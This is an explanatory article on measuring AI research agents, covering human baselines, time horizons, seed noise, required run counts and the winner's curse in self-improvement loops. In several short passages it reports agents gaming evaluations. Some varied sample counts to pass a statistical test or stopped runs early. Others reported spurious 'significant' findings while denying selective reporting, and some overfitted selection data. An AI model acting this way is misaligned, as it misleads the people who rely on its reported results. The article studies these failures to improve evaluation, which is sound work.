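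With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. According to podcast host Nathan Labenz, humans need time to understand a problem and accomplish little in the first two hours. The agents of 2024 made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops.

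The 32-hour human result is the best of four eight-hour attempts, mostly by different people, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem of what one person can do with more time. One person working for four days could do better, by building on the first day's work, or worse, by getting stuck on a bad idea that three other people would have avoided. The comparison also changes if the budget is elapsed time. Four people working in parallel finish after eight hours, while 64 half-hour agent attempts could finish in half an hour, given enough GPUs.

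All of this describes models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Newer models do far better, although the available scores use a different scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page takes METR's later runs and counts each as a pass or a fail:

| Model | Share of runs passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
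| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These percentages can't go on the same graph as the human scores, because a pass doesn't show how far a run exceeded the pass mark. But they show that the old crossover at eight hours can't be used to judge current agents. Opus 4.6 scores close to the maximum on the pass/fail version of the test, and several stronger models have come out since.

The general pattern may still hold even if the specific numbers do not. In METR's July 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun, agents again beat the estimated human rate of progress at first but fell behind as spending grew. Testing only one budget, small or large, would have given a misleading answer in both studies.

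### Is it fair to count the best attempt?

Counting the best of many attempts makes sense if that is how people will use agents. At $4 an hour, a company that wants faster code can start 16 agents, time the 16 programs and keep the fastest, even if the other 15 are useless. An evaluator who counted only the average attempt would miss an advantage agents have over human engineers, which is that anyone can run more copies of them.

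To benefit from several attempts, someone has to recognise the best one, and that may require an answer key. In Wang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench experiment, more than two-thirds of the gain from five attempts disappeared when the method for choosing among them had no access to the tests.

The problem is worse for open-ended research. The automated reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested was barely able to distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones, so it would be little help in choosing the best of 16. An expert would have to read them all, and those hours should count toward the agent's budget.

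The fair rule therefore depends on the task. If there is a quick and reliable way to measure results, such as timing a program, it is reasonable to count the agent's best attempt. The evaluator should then measure that attempt again, because its score may have been lucky, and should let the human side use its best attempt too. If no such measurement exists, the relevant result is the average attempt or the one the agent itself picks. Making many attempts is also impractical for large experiments, such as running 64 copies of one that needs a hundred GPUs for a week.

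### Who are the humans?

An agent can beat the average expert and still lose to a good one, because the average combines weak and strong attempts. In RE-Bench, 18% of expert attempts scored zero in eight hours, while 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution.

Chen and colleagues recruited their researchers through Surge AI, a company that supplies human work for AI projects. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the bad behaviours in the study. They chose the behaviour they felt most confident about, and a second expert checked every proposal. However, Chen and colleagues note that researchers at the leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop strong ideas.

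Human participants' incentives can greatly affect a comparison with a model, depending on the measure. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different definition, based on the task length at which the success rates of the model and METR's human participants cross. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the post's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 would fall from 444 billion minutes (about 800,000 years) to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date of human-level performance would move much less, from early to late 2026. A measure this sensitive is a poor summary of what a model can do, but the example shows why it matters how hard the human participants tried.

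Familiarity with the task has the same effect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because participants know much less about the task than a professional who does similar work every day. A programmer who maintains a piece of software may need 20 minutes for a fix that would take an equally skilled programmer new to the code an afternoon. The right comparison depends on whom the agent would replace or assist.

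### Uncertain human times

Many comparisons use human times from an earlier study instead of running humans and agents side by side, and those times can be rough. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR set the human times for its 228 software tasks. Typically about four people attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

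Data on human completion times are thinnest for long tasks, which are the ones needed to test the newest models. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. One of METR's task contributors complains in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data listed the easy version of a task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

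Leaving out failed attempts also makes a task look shorter than it is, so a model that solves it gets too little credit. Suppose two people finish a task in four hours and two others give up after six. The average of the successes is four hours, although half of the people needed more than six.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the time horizons in November while treating human times as uncertain. The reanalysis allowed for failed attempts, the small number of people per task and tasks where no human had succeeded. The confidence intervals became 14% wider. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

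This uncertainty carries over to any speedup calculated from the human time. Suppose an agent takes one hour on a task with a listed human time of 12 hours. The speedup is 12, but if the human time could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true speedup could be anywhere from about 5 to 28. Running the agent again would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is in the human time.

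Errors in the human times affect trends much less than they affect the horizons themselves. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10%. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, for instance, the long tasks would look too short and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

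Even accurate human times would be an inconsistent measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Difficulty for a model therefore increases much less between three-minute and 30-minute tasks than between 30-minute and five-hour tasks, although the human time increases tenfold in both cases. In a March note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) thought that letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human time was unlikely to move the results outside the published confidence intervals. Those intervals are wide, however. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

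Better human measurements would help, but they get more expensive as models improve and the tasks get longer. A benchmark needs dozens of tasks, and paying four people $150 an hour to attempt just one costs $7,200 if the task takes 12 hours and $24,000 if it takes 40.

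## How large must a gain be to exceed run-to-run noise?

Changing the seed alone can change a result, so a small gain may be noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained open language models to reason in Greek and saw almost no change in accuracy. They blamed the training data and built five more datasets before checking how much the seed mattered. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than the largest effect they had been trying to explain, which was 6.3 points.

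The usual measure of noise is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average. Here it is 4.4 points, but three runs give a very poor estimate. If the noise follows a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The noise may not follow one, since two of the runs agree and the third did far worse. In the bad run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional breakdown rather than ordinary variation between runs.

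### Where the variation comes from

The seed usually fixes both the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the training data, and the two can matter to different degrees. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) had tried a series of changes to a small language model. The best brought a 2% improvement and another only 0.3%. He then trained seven more models to measure the noise. The starting values made quite a large difference, while randomness during the rest of training made very little.

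Zanolini and Le could not tell whether starting values or data order caused more noise, even with 20 runs for each. They ran a version of autoresearch on a small desktop computer, where five minutes of training allowed only 20 steps. The standard deviation was 0.0140 bits per byte across runs with different starting values and 0.0185 across runs with different data orders. The second is 1.32 times the first, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 0.83 to 2.10, which includes 1.

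Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs. Because the GPU rounds each sum, a different order gives a very slightly different result, and thousands of training steps can magnify the difference. In Prime Intellect's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, this GPU noise was much smaller than the noise from changing the seed.

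The agent adds variation of its own. A language model's output is partly random, so an agent restarted with the same instructions will try different ideas in a different order and end up with a different recipe. Running the final recipe on 20 seeds does not measure this variation, which matters much more for a claim about the agent ("this system can speed up training") than for a claim about the recipe ("this code trains faster").

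Many papers quote an error bar that covers none of this variation, only how much the score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. For the Greek test, that error was ±3.4 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.7, well under half the standard deviation across seeds. In other cases, the choice of questions adds more noise than repeated runs do. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026), a search program redesigned an agent that explores a building to answer questions about it. The success rate rose from 44.3% to 48.3%, and repeated passes over the same test differed by only about 0.6 points. Yet the confidence interval for the gain ran from −3.3 to +11.3 points, presumably because the test had too few questions. Running the same test more often would not have narrowed the interval much.

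### Prime Intellect's rule for a record

In Prime Intellect's 153 runs, agents based on 18 models each had eight GPUs. They all started from the same training script and tried to reach the speedrun's target loss of 3.28 in fewer steps.

To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it could not change. A program it also could not change then checked that the eight losses averaged below 3.27859, instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe whose true loss was exactly 3.28 would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries.

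This is enough to work out how noisy a single run is. An average of n runs is less noisy than one run, and its standard deviation, called the standard error, is s/√n. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-thousand result lies 3.09 standard errors from the true value. The margin is 3.28 − 3.27859 = 0.00141, so

3.09 × s/√8 = 0.00141

which gives s = 0.0013. That is only 0.04% of the loss, but many of the improvements that agents find are just as small.

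Under the strict rule, a recipe with a true loss of exactly 3.27859 fails half the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a recipe needs a true loss of about 3.2780, and the agent has to add training steps to reach it. This raised the baseline from the leaderboard's 3,250 steps to 3,290, an increase of 1.2% with no change to the method. The median improvement on the speedrun's main track is also 1.2%, according to Zanolini and Le. An evaluator who checked the baseline by the strict rule and the agent's recipe by a looser one could therefore report a typical-sized record even if the agent had changed nothing.

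Prime Intellect locked the seeds and the number of runs because agents in its earlier experiments had exploited the freedom to choose them. Some had varied the number of samples to pass the statistical test, and others had stopped runs far too early.

The agents also had to judge noise in their own experiments, and some did so much better than others. Their instructions gave a noise estimate that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent discovered GPU noise under a fixed seed, which Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned.

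Weaker models abandoned a whole family of ideas after a bad result on one seed, or discarded gains too small to set a record on their own. Stronger models tried borderline ideas on three seeds and ran eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. After adding a change, they also removed earlier ones in turn to see which still helped, and one late retest by Fable 5 saved 31 steps. Good measurement probably contributed to the better records, but the study can't show how much because the models that measured noise well were also better at other things.

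### How many runs does a comparison need?

Prime Intellect's target is a fixed number, so only one side of the comparison is noisy. Usually an evaluator has to run both the old and the new method. With n runs on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = s × √(2/n)

The evaluator then has to choose two risks. One is the chance of crediting a change that does nothing, often set at 5%. On a bell curve, this means accepting only a measured gain of at least 1.645 standard errors. The other is the chance of missing a real gain. To catch it 80% of the time (a "power" of 80%), the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors above that bar. If z_a stands for 1.645, z_b for 0.84 and d for the true gain, then d = (z_a + z_b) × SE. Solving for n gives

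n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

For the speedrun's noise, s = 0.0013, and a true gain of d = 0.001, n = 2 × 2.49² × 0.0013² / 0.001² = 20.9, so the evaluator needs 21 runs each of the old and new methods. At 1.4 GPU-hours per run, the average in Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, the 42 runs would take about 59 GPU-hours.

The number of runs rises with the square of the noise and falls with the square of the gain:

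| True gain in loss | Gain divided by noise | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.4 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 21 |
| 0.002 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.004 | 3.1 | 2 |

An agent that runs the old and new code once each and keeps whichever scores better will accept a true gain of 0.001 about 71% of the time, and a change that does nothing 50% of the time. This can still be a sensible way to search, since the agent can later retest the changes it keeps, but it doesn't reliably show that any particular change works.

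Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied the same formula with stricter settings: a 5% test for a difference in either direction, and 90% power. They would have needed about 11 seeds per version to confirm their largest effect of 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources to run even 11, so they stopped using accuracy as a measure and looked for changes too big to be noise. For example, the models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts before training, but afterwards they reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time.

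Large effects take few runs to confirm. In Zanolini and Le's set-up, halving the setting that controls the model's depth improved the score by 0.353 bits per byte, about nine times the noise, and a few seeds were enough to show it. When they doubled one of the learning rates, which control the size of the training steps, the measured difference was −0.002, with an interval from −0.017 to 0.013. These data are consistent with either a small gain or a small loss, though such a result is sometimes reported as "no effect".

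The formula assumes that both methods are equally noisy. If they are not, 2s² becomes the sum of the two squared standard deviations. When Zanolini and Le repeated part of their experiment with ten seeds, the original recipe had a standard deviation of 0.011. A version with half the depth and half the batch size (the amount of text per step) had a standard deviation of 0.112, ten times as much. Planning the comparison from the original recipe's noise alone would have led to far too few runs.

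### Sharing seeds between the two methods

An evaluator can often save runs by testing the old and new methods on the same seeds. For each seed, the evaluator subtracts one method's score from the other's, and the average of these differences is the measured gain. If a seed happens to give a good start, it helps both methods, so the subtraction cancels most of the luck.

How much this saves depends on the correlation between the two methods' scores on the same seed, written ρ. It is 0 if a seed that suits one method says nothing about the other, and 1 if the two always rise and fall together by the same amount. The number of pairs needed is

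n = 2(1 − ρ)(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

In the example with a gain of 0.001, the number of runs needed per side falls from 21 to 11 when ρ is 0.5 and to three when ρ is 0.9. Three pairs are too few to estimate the noise in the differences reliably, though, so the evaluator must already know it.

The agents that had discovered GPU noise compared recipes on the same seed. Repeating a run on one seed changes the loss very little, so they could detect differences too small for an ordinary comparison with the same compute. In one published trace, Kimi K3 used a small simulation to find settings that looked better in theory, then tried them in training. The loss was 3.28895, compared with 3.28684 for the standard settings. Even if the settings made no difference, two runs on different seeds would differ by at least this much (0.0021) about a quarter of the time. On a shared seed, the same gap would be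 good evidence that the new settings were worse, at least for that seed.

A change may help on one seed and not another, so the pairs have to cover several seeds. Twenty repeats on a single seed measure GPU noise very precisely but don't show whether the change helps on other seeds.

Pairing can also fail to help. Zanolini and Le used the same ten seeds for four recipes: the original, one with a smaller batch, one with less depth, and one with both changes. They were testing whether the two changes helped more together than their separate gains would suggest. They predicted in writing beforehand that the extra benefit would be positive, with an interval that excluded zero. The estimate was 0.071, but its interval ran from −0.014 to 0.155, so the prediction failed. The standard error was 0.037. The recipes' standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.040 without shared seeds, so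 sharing them hardly reduced the noise, probably because the same seed doesn't produce the same starting values in a model of a different size. Pairing works best for small changes that leave the model's shape and data alone, and small changes are also the ones that need it.

### Testing the check with unchanged code

All these calculations rest on assumptions about the noise. Running a check on code that changes nothing measures its false-positive rate more directly. Any gain the check reports is false, so the rate is the share of attempts that pass.

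Zanolini and Le renamed a variable in their training code from t_start to t_begin, a three-line edit that doesn't affect the computation. They submitted it 20 times to a check that ran the old and new code once each and accepted any improvement. The check accepted the edit eight times. With only 20 submissions, the true acceptance rate could be from 19% to 64%, which includes the expected 50%. A prize scheme that paid $100 for each thousandth of a bit per byte would have paid $8,480 for the renaming.

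They also tried a stricter check, with three runs on each side and a required gain of at least 0.0309. It rejected the renamed variable in all six decisions. Six is too few to show much, since a check that let through a third of useless changes would still have a 9% chance of rejecting all six. However, the noise measured for this recipe, 0.0163, implies that the check should pass only about 1% of useless changes.

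However, the agent writes the new code and so affects how noisy it is. If a useless change doubled the noise of the new version, its chance of passing the same check would rise from 1% to about 7%. This can happen without the agent intending it, because a loop that keeps whatever passes will tend to keep versions with erratic scores, which pass by luck more often. An evaluator can catch this by measuring the spread of the new version's scores as well as their average.

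Mengye Ren's *Outerloop* (2026), which Zanolini and Le cite, reports a much larger null test, with 693 runs of unchanged code on a benchmark modelled on the speedrun. The benchmark's rule credits a change only if it saves at least 64 training steps. Ren estimated from these runs that, with one seed, the rule would still credit about one in seven changes with no real effect. If the noise follows a bell curve, 64 steps is 1.07 standard errors, and reducing the false-positive rate to 5% would take either a margin of about 99 steps or more runs per change.

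A null test can also reveal mistakes. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and rewrites its own tools and notes. Each proposed change had to pass a test that compared the system's accuracy with and without it. For a day, a five-character bug in the scoring code made the two versions tie every time, and since a tie counted as a pass, every proposal passed. Nobody noticed because the system appeared to be working. Submitting a deliberately harmful change would have exposed the bug. Chen and Feng now ignore the test's result unless the unchanged version reproduces at least 70% of the answers it is known to have got right.

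Even a good check on each change leaves some false gains in the final result, particularly when the agent has chosen among hundreds of candidates. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a final audit for an agent that works on aerospace control problems. After the agent finishes, the audit measures the seed noise for that particular problem, reruns the best configuration on new seeds, and requires the gain to exceed the noise by a margin fixed in advance. It also tests the individual edits and removes those that aren't needed.

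### Starting the agent again

A recipe that passes all these checks is good, but the agent may find such a recipe only occasionally. To learn what to expect from the agent, an evaluator has to run the whole research process several times.

*ResearchGym*'s 15 runs with a GPT-5 agent, only one of which beat the older methods, were three attempts at each of five tasks. The average result was far below the best of three:

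| Task and measure | Average of three runs | Best of three | Older method supplied to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones (accuracy, %) | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 |
| Reading materials-science text (F1 score) | 14.0 | 41.9 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (average return) | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 |
| Explaining predictions on time series (CPD score) | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 |

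Averaged over the five tasks, the agent scored 0.39 times as much as the original papers' methods, and its best runs scored 0.76 times as much. (These are plain ratios of scores, so an agent can score above 0.9 and still be worse than the baseline.)

The only success came on the time-series task, where one run scored 0.589, well above the original paper's 0.463. Someone who had seen only that run could have truthfully reported that an agent beat a leading conference paper. The success was partial, because the agent's best score on a second version of the same measure was 0.525, below the older method's 0.573. If the runs are treated as independent, one success in 15 gives a 95% interval of 0.2% to 32% for the success rate.

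Variation of this kind is far from normally distributed. On the materials-science task, the average of the three runs is exactly a third of the best score, so the other two must have counted as zero. An average and standard deviation describe such results badly, and the sample-size formula is a poor guide to them. Listing every run, or giving the share that finished and the share that beat the baseline, is more informative.

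The variation also makes it hard to compare agents. *ResearchGym* includes results for Codex and Claude Code, apparently from one run per task, with average ratios of 0.62 and 0.24. If these agents vary as much from run to run as the GPT-5 agent did, the difference between their averages is less than two standard errors. Codex may well be better at these tasks, but one run per task is weak evidence that it is.

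Agents are more consistent on tasks that give a quick, reliable score after every experiment. Gao and colleagues ran their team of agents three times on the nanochat training task. The runs took 75, 64 and 62 experiments and ended with losses of 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780 bits per byte, a standard deviation of 0.0010. They took different routes, and the big improvements came at different times, depending on when the agents happened to try a few important ideas. A claim about the final loss is therefore safer here than a claim about how quickly the agents reached it, such as the "1.9× faster" that Gao and colleagues report.

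*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* found something similar when it repeated the search twice from scratch for three of its combinations of agent and search method. The lists of edits from the three searches overlapped by more than 75%, although the edits came in a different order. But a repeatable search can still produce a worse agent. In one combination, 18 of 20 edits were the same, yet the redesigned agent from the original search had a success rate nine points lower than the starting agent. Chen and Feng's results were less consistent. Across 49 configurations of their image-checking system, the best result of a single run often did not recur when the system learned from a different stream of images.

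In Prime Intellect's study, two runs of the same model with the same software ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If that is the average gap and the results follow a bell curve, a single run has a standard deviation of about 48 steps. The sample size in the formula is the number of agent runs, regardless of how many training runs each one contains. Detecting a true difference of 50 steps between two models would take 12 runs of each, or about 4,600 GPU-hours if every run uses eight GPUs for 24 hours. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, which is enough to detect a difference of about 100 steps.

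Prime Intellect acknowledges the high variance but argues that the results still separate the models into tiers. That seems right for the widest gaps. Fable 5's final record was 2,726 steps and GPT-5.5's was 3,234, a difference of more than ten standard deviations, although Fable 5 also ran for much longer. The order of neighbouring models is less certain. Opus 5 finished ahead of Kimi K3, with 2,920 steps to 2,930. If final results vary as much as those after 24 hours, confirming a true difference of ten steps would take about 285 runs of each model.

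## Why does the best of many experiments look better than it is?

The calculations so far apply to a change that the evaluator picked before seeing any scores. An agent tries many changes and keeps the one with the best score, and luck probably raised that change's score.

Suppose an agent tests 16 changes that do nothing. Each score is the true value plus noise, and the average of the 16 is about right. But the agent reports the best score, and if the noise follows a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than the true value. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0013, the best of 16 useless changes would appear to lower the loss by 0.0023. Confirming a real gain of 0.001, less than half that size, would take 21 runs with the change and 21 without it.

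Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. If no change has any effect, the best score is expected to exceed the average by κ standard deviations, where κ depends only on the number of tries. It is 1.03 for four tries, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and about 3.1 for 700, the number of experiments in Karpathy's two-day run. The same inflation occurs when an agent tests changes one at a time and compares each new score with the best so far, because after 100 useless experiments its record is the best of 100.

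Readers may not know how many tries a result was chosen from. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) tested agents on simulated data where every true effect was zero. Asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time. A single honest test would have a false-positive rate of 5%. Reporting the best of about 15 independent tests would raise that rate to 54%, and the best of about 41 would raise it to 88%. Some agents selected their results heavily while claiming that they had not.

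### How much of the winner's lead is real?

Most changes do something, so the winner is usually better than average as well as luckier than average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that separates the two. Their model covers one round of a loop. An agent proposes K changes to the current version and scores them all on a selection set, the data that decides which changes it keeps. For each change,

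measured gain = true gain + c + noise

Here c is an error that all K changes share, because the agent compares them all with the same current version. If that version happened to score two points too low, every change looks two points better than it is. The noise is the error that belongs to one change alone, and s is its standard deviation. The true gains also vary, with a standard deviation of t. The shrinkage factor is

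h = t² / (t² + s²)

This is the share of the winner's lead over the average change that is real. It is close to 1 when the noise is small and close to 0 when the changes hardly differ. The measured lead is κ√(t² + s²) on average, so the expected overstatement is

(1 − h) × κ × √(t² + s²)

plus the average of c, which is zero on a fresh selection set. If the changes do nothing, t and h are zero and the formula gives κ × s, as in the first example.

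If an agent proposes four changes and t and s are both 7 percentage points of accuracy, which is plausible with 16 test questions, then h is 0.5. The winner appears 10.2 points better than the average change, but 5.1 of those points are luck. With 256 questions, the noise, s, falls to a quarter, or 1.75 points. The overstatement falls further, to a twelfth, or 0.4 points, because luck also determines the winner less often.

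If the average change is harmful, the winner can be worse than the current version. For example, if the average change lowers performance by 9 points, the winner in the example with 16 questions would appear 1.2 points better than the current version but would really be 3.9 points worse, and a loop that keeps whatever scores better would keep it.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were to sort questions into 50 types (TREC), sort bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solve school maths problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instructions and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instructions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on the selection set, a rule known as greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang also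 scored the instructions on 600 held-out questions that the loop never used. They wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the first run.

The table shows averages over eight greedy loops for each row and set size, in percentage points. "Excess" is the final selection-set score minus the accuracy on held-out questions.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
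|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. On Banking77, the score on the small selection set rose by 12.5 points even though the instructions had become slightly worse.

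Most of the proposed rewrites were harmful. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by between 0.2 and 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write them made little difference.

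A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when it started from a competent instruction. With 16 questions, the average reported gains across its loops were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

These experiments covered only instructions for fairly small models, but *AgentSWE* (2026) found a similar gap when coding agents tried to improve other agents. Over 25 runs, the average gain was 13.1 points on the 10 to 50 cases used for development and 1.8 points on held-out cases. In nine runs, the score rose on the development cases and fell on the held-out ones.

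An inflated score doesn't always mean a worse result. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that improves instructions automatically. With 16 selection questions, it showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC when the real one was 19.2. The real gain with 256 questions was no better, at 18.9 points, probably because a small set is cheap to score and left GEPA time to try many more instructions. (GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so their published gains don't have this bias.)

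### Do stricter rules help?

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before keeping a change. This worked for single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and a rule calibrated on earlier runs did 0.77 points better.

Over whole runs on a reused selection set, none of the rules that Hu and Tang tested beat greedy acceptance. With 16 questions, the calibrated rule finished 2.1 points behind (standard error 1.1), and a rule that chose the winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points behind (standard error 1.2). An ordinary significance test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. With the smaller model, it accepted only two changes in eight runs, compared with 22 for greedy acceptance, so it missed most of the large gains available.

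Correcting the final report is easier than correcting the search. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and one from late in the loop on 64 questions that the loop had not used for selection. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 questions uses to score its candidates. The check removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average true gain was 6.2 points, so a check with 64 questions often can't show whether a particular loop improved the instruction. Measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

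### Using the same test again and again

Most loops score every round on the same questions, so a candidate that wins partly by luck keeps its inflated score in later rounds. With fresh questions each round, there would still be lucky winners, but the next round would score each one again without that luck. In the greedy loops with 16 questions, the inflation averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 over the last ten, after adjusting for luck in the starting instruction's score.

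A second problem is what *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls adaptive dependence. The agent sees how its earlier changes scored and uses those scores to design the next one, so the new change is partly fitted to the questions in the test set. Standard corrections for multiple tests allow for many candidates and rounds, but assume nobody used the test data to design the candidates.

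In an extreme example from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 tasks from the model's results on 32 of them. After each attempt, the agent learned its average error on six models. Over 34 attempts, this error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

Fresh questions can also make the search worse. In a small comparison by Hu and Tang, with three runs of each kind, loops with fresh questions accepted 33 changes and gained 14.4 points, while loops with a reused set accepted 16 and gained 21.3. This is possibly because a lucky score is hard to beat, which keeps out harmful changes along with some good ones. Fresh questions remove that obstacle, so when most proposals are harmful, real accuracy can gradually fall even though every accepted change shows a measured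 gain.

Sun and colleagues keep reusing the same test set but tell the agent only which change, if any, they accepted. This leaves a finite number of possible histories, so the evaluator can make the test strict enough to cover all of them. The smallest gain the test can reliably detect grows slowly, even though the test becomes much stricter. With eight candidates per round and a total error risk of 5%, the error risk allowed for each comparison falls from 0.0016 in the first round to about 6 × 10⁻²¹ in round 100 after five acceptances. If the evaluator has 10,000 test items and two versions disagree on 5% of them, the smallest detectable gain rises from about 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points between those two rounds.

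In a trial with 200 rounds of changes to a program that classifies forest types, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were false improvements, compared with none under the strict rule. Final accuracy under the strict rule was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives, so the false improvements did little damage. The strict rule is mainly useful to someone who wants to claim that each change helped.

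Reusing a selection set is much less of a problem when the set is large and the agent can't see its contents. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran Claude agents on eight tasks, for up to several hundred rounds each, with selection sets of at least 5,000 items. Scores on the selection sets stayed close to scores on held-out data throughout. Telling the agents only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best worked just as well as giving them the score.

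The same agents overfitted once Bertran and colleagues let them read the selection data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the selection score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. A fresh agent given only the training data and a very short description of the method could not reproduce these advantages, so trying to reproduce a score this way can serve as a test for overfitting. The test caught all 38 cases and wrongly flagged six of the other 64 checkpoints.

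### Training, selection and test data

The simplest protection is to divide the data into three parts before the search starts. The agent can use the training set freely. Scores on the selection set determine which changes are kept, and the agent sees those scores but not the answers. The evaluator uses the final test set once, after the agent has stopped. Picking the best of ten finished programs by their final test scores turns the test set into another selection set.

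*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelled data in data-science competitions into three parts. The agent trains on 80%, another 10% guides the search, and the last 10% is used to choose the final program, which is then scored on a separate hidden test. Earlier agents got worse when they searched for longer, and researchers blamed overfitting. With fixed, hidden evaluation data, the decline disappeared, and after 72 hours the results were 18.4 percentile points better than when the agents scored themselves. Choosing the final program with the same data that guided the search worked nearly as well as using the separate 10%. The earlier decline therefore came mostly from noisy, inconsistent scoring, at least for searches of this length.

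Choosing from a shortlist of programs takes little data. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) points out that an old statistical guarantee still applies if the programs are frozen and the search never used the selection data. The possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of programs, so a longer shortlist needs little extra data, though a more precise choice needs more.

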